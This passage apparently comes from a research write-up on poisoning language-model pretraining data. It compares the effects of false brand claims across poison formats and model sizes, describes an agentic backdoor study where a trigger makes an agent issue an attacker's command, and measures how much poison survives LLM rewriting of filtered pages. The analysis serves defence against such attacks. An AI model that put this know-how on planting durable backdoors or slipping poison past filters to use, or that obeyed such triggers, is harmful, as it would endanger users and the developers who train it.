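In these runs, a false claim's effect also seemed to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data, as it does for backdoors. The 65-million-parameter model poisoned at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model poisoned at 0.001% were trained on almost the same amount of poison, 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Before instruction tuning, their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poison's share differed by a factor of ten.

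In another, less clear comparison, the lower share of poison may have weakened the effect. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on 600,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% trained on 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. Model size differs in both comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of share.

### Does natural-looking text lose its effect?

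The last row of the table suggests a trade-off for an attacker. A chat transcript in the middle of a web page is easy to recognise and remove. Text without labels is harder to spot, but in the largest model it left no preference after tuning. If this held generally, making poison look natural enough to pass a filter would also make it harmless.

The table doesn't support such a general rule. In the two smallest models, the unlabelled text had the strongest effect of the three formats after tuning. It ranked lower only in the larger models, where all the remaining effects are small and probably noisy. The tests used 20 questions for each of three pairs, so a single changed answer shifts a simple average over all 60 questions by 1.7 points. A difference of two or three points between formats could easily be chance.

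With the transcript format, a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference to how far the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted, which is another reason to suspect noise. The shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate, 3.3 at the middle one and 2.6 at the highest.

The choice of test may also have put the unlabelled text at a disadvantage. Graf and colleagues tested each untuned model in the format of its own poison, but tested all the tuned models in a chat format, which resembles the transcripts most. The unlabelled text could have left the tuned models with a preference that didn't show up in chat format.

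The unlabelled format is still a question followed by an answer, with only the labels missing, so it is also not the kind of text a quality classifier is most likely to reward. An encyclopedic article about car makers that presented one of them as better would be closer to what scores well, but the experiment did not include one.

In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with a different attack. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

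They compared poison written as chat transcripts with poison written as ordinary technical documents. They also compared a rare trigger string with an ordinary one that some users' requests would contain anyway. The table shows the share of tasks on which the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | Poison as transcripts | Poison as ordinary documents |
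|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary string | 3.2% | 92.7% |

Poison written as prose persisted much better than poison written as transcripts, and the effect grew with model size. With the ordinary trigger and ordinary documents, the smallest model issued the command 13.1% of the time and the middle-sized model 51.9% of the time. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger.

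Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a habit of replying in a certain way from transcripts, which later chat training can easily overwrite. From documents that present the connection as a fact, it may learn something more general that nothing in clean chat data corrects. This explanation fits their results, but their documents also covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles, while the other study repeated 40 texts per brand pair. That variety could explain some of the difference in how long the poison lasted.

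The kind of attack also matters. Unlike a backdoor, a brand preference has to compete with clean text on the same subject, possibly including the balanced example answers used to train assistants. Even so, the brand preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted survived tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the fading in the smaller study is not a dependable trend either. They tested 50 pairs of products and 50 of facts, so it is less likely that a few unusual brands determined the result.

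The agent backdoor was far weaker at low poison rates. In single runs with the rare trigger and ordinary documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 20.0% of tasks when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, 0.8% when 0.01% were, and 1.4% when 0.0005% were. The researchers attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. They did not try the more effective ordinary trigger at these rates.

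This study doesn't show that prose that changes a model can also pass a filter, because the poison was added to FineWeb after filtering. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary documents give a filter little to detect, which seems plausible for a quality classifier. FineWeb's fixed rules might be a bigger obstacle, since they removed nearly all the real software documentation that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested and could remove some of the poison too.

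Results from small models and three pairs of brands aren't enough to show that natural text is weaker, and a larger study with a different attack suggests the opposite. A proper test would train larger models on several versions of the same poison, from transcript to encyclopedia article, and cover many more subjects. It would also need to score each version with a filter, since the version with the strongest effect may not pass.

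### Rewriting after the filters

Some developers have a language model rewrite the text that passes the filter, then train on the rewritten version or on both versions. In Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), a method that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, a model rephrases web pages in a cleaner style, such as that of Wikipedia. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset also includes rephrased web pages. Rewriting is meant to get more useful training text from untidy pages, but it also changes any poison they contain.

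For each of the four attacks from the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, Graf and colleagues took between 257 and 310 pages that had passed the quality filters. Following WRAP, they split the text into passages of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each passage separately in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked whether the poison was still there.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
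|---|---|---|
| False or biased claim | The claim, in any wording | 65.3% |
| Jailbreak | The trigger string | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions | A phrase repeated word for word after the trigger | 1.0% |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text and change the words, so it should preserve a claim that Boeing is better than Airbus. A model prompted to paraphrase in good English will usually drop random characters, because they have no meaning, and will tend to remove a sentence that repeats the one before.

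When documents carrying the jailbreak poison were rewritten, the harmful answers survived in 70.0% of them, but the trigger, the attacker's secret string, survived in only 6.7%. Most of the rewritten documents therefore still contained harmful text but no longer connected it to the trigger.

At these rates, some attacks would require far more documents if the developer trains only on the rewritten text. To have 250 documents left after rewriting, an attacker would need about 21,000 with gibberish (250 / 0.012), 3,700 with a jailbreak trigger (250 / 0.067), or 380 with a false claim.

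Rewriting protects less when developers also keep the original pages, as in the even mixture from *Recycling the Web*. If every page appears once in each form, the original copy still contains the gibberish that passed the filter. A false claim would appear an average of 1.65 times per poisoned page, because 65.3% of the rewritten copies repeat it.

Rewriting may also make false claims harder to find. A comment's casual tone and its place below the article usually identify it as a reader's opinion. Those signs may disappear when a model rephrases the comment in encyclopedic prose, perhaps in the same passage as the end of the article. The model could also word copies of one claim from many sites differently, so a search for repeated text might miss them. Graf and colleagues didn't test either possibility, but they found that the question-and-answer format survived in only 34.3% of the documents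 with false claims. A filter that looked for that format would miss about half of the claims that remained.

The order of rewriting and scoring also matters. If a developer rewrites pages before scoring them, false claims take on the encyclopedic style that raises scores. If the developer scores pages first, a false claim has to pass in its original wording, but once it passes, the quality score won't remove it.

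The test used one rewriting model and one set of instructions, and the rates for backdoors come mainly from one odd-looking trigger. Other triggers the researchers tried survived as often or less often. None resembled the ordinary trigger in the study of agents, where the poison states a rule in plain prose. A paraphrase might preserve such a rule about as well as it preserves a claim about aircraft.

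About a third of the false claims disappeared, though the instructions asked only for better English. Graf and colleagues don't explain why. The rewriter may have shortened some passages or dropped remarks that didn't fit the surrounding text. A developer could also instruct it to leave out unsupported comparisons or correct false statements, but it would need to recognise them, and six language models had mixed success at a similar task on Poison Fountain's output. A rewriter following such instructions could also remove honest opinions and introduce new errors.

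Nobody trained a model on the rewritten pages, so the 65.3% measures how many claims remain in the text, not how much they affect a model. Rewriting could reduce a claim's effect by making it less emphatic, or increase it by repeating the claim in many wordings.
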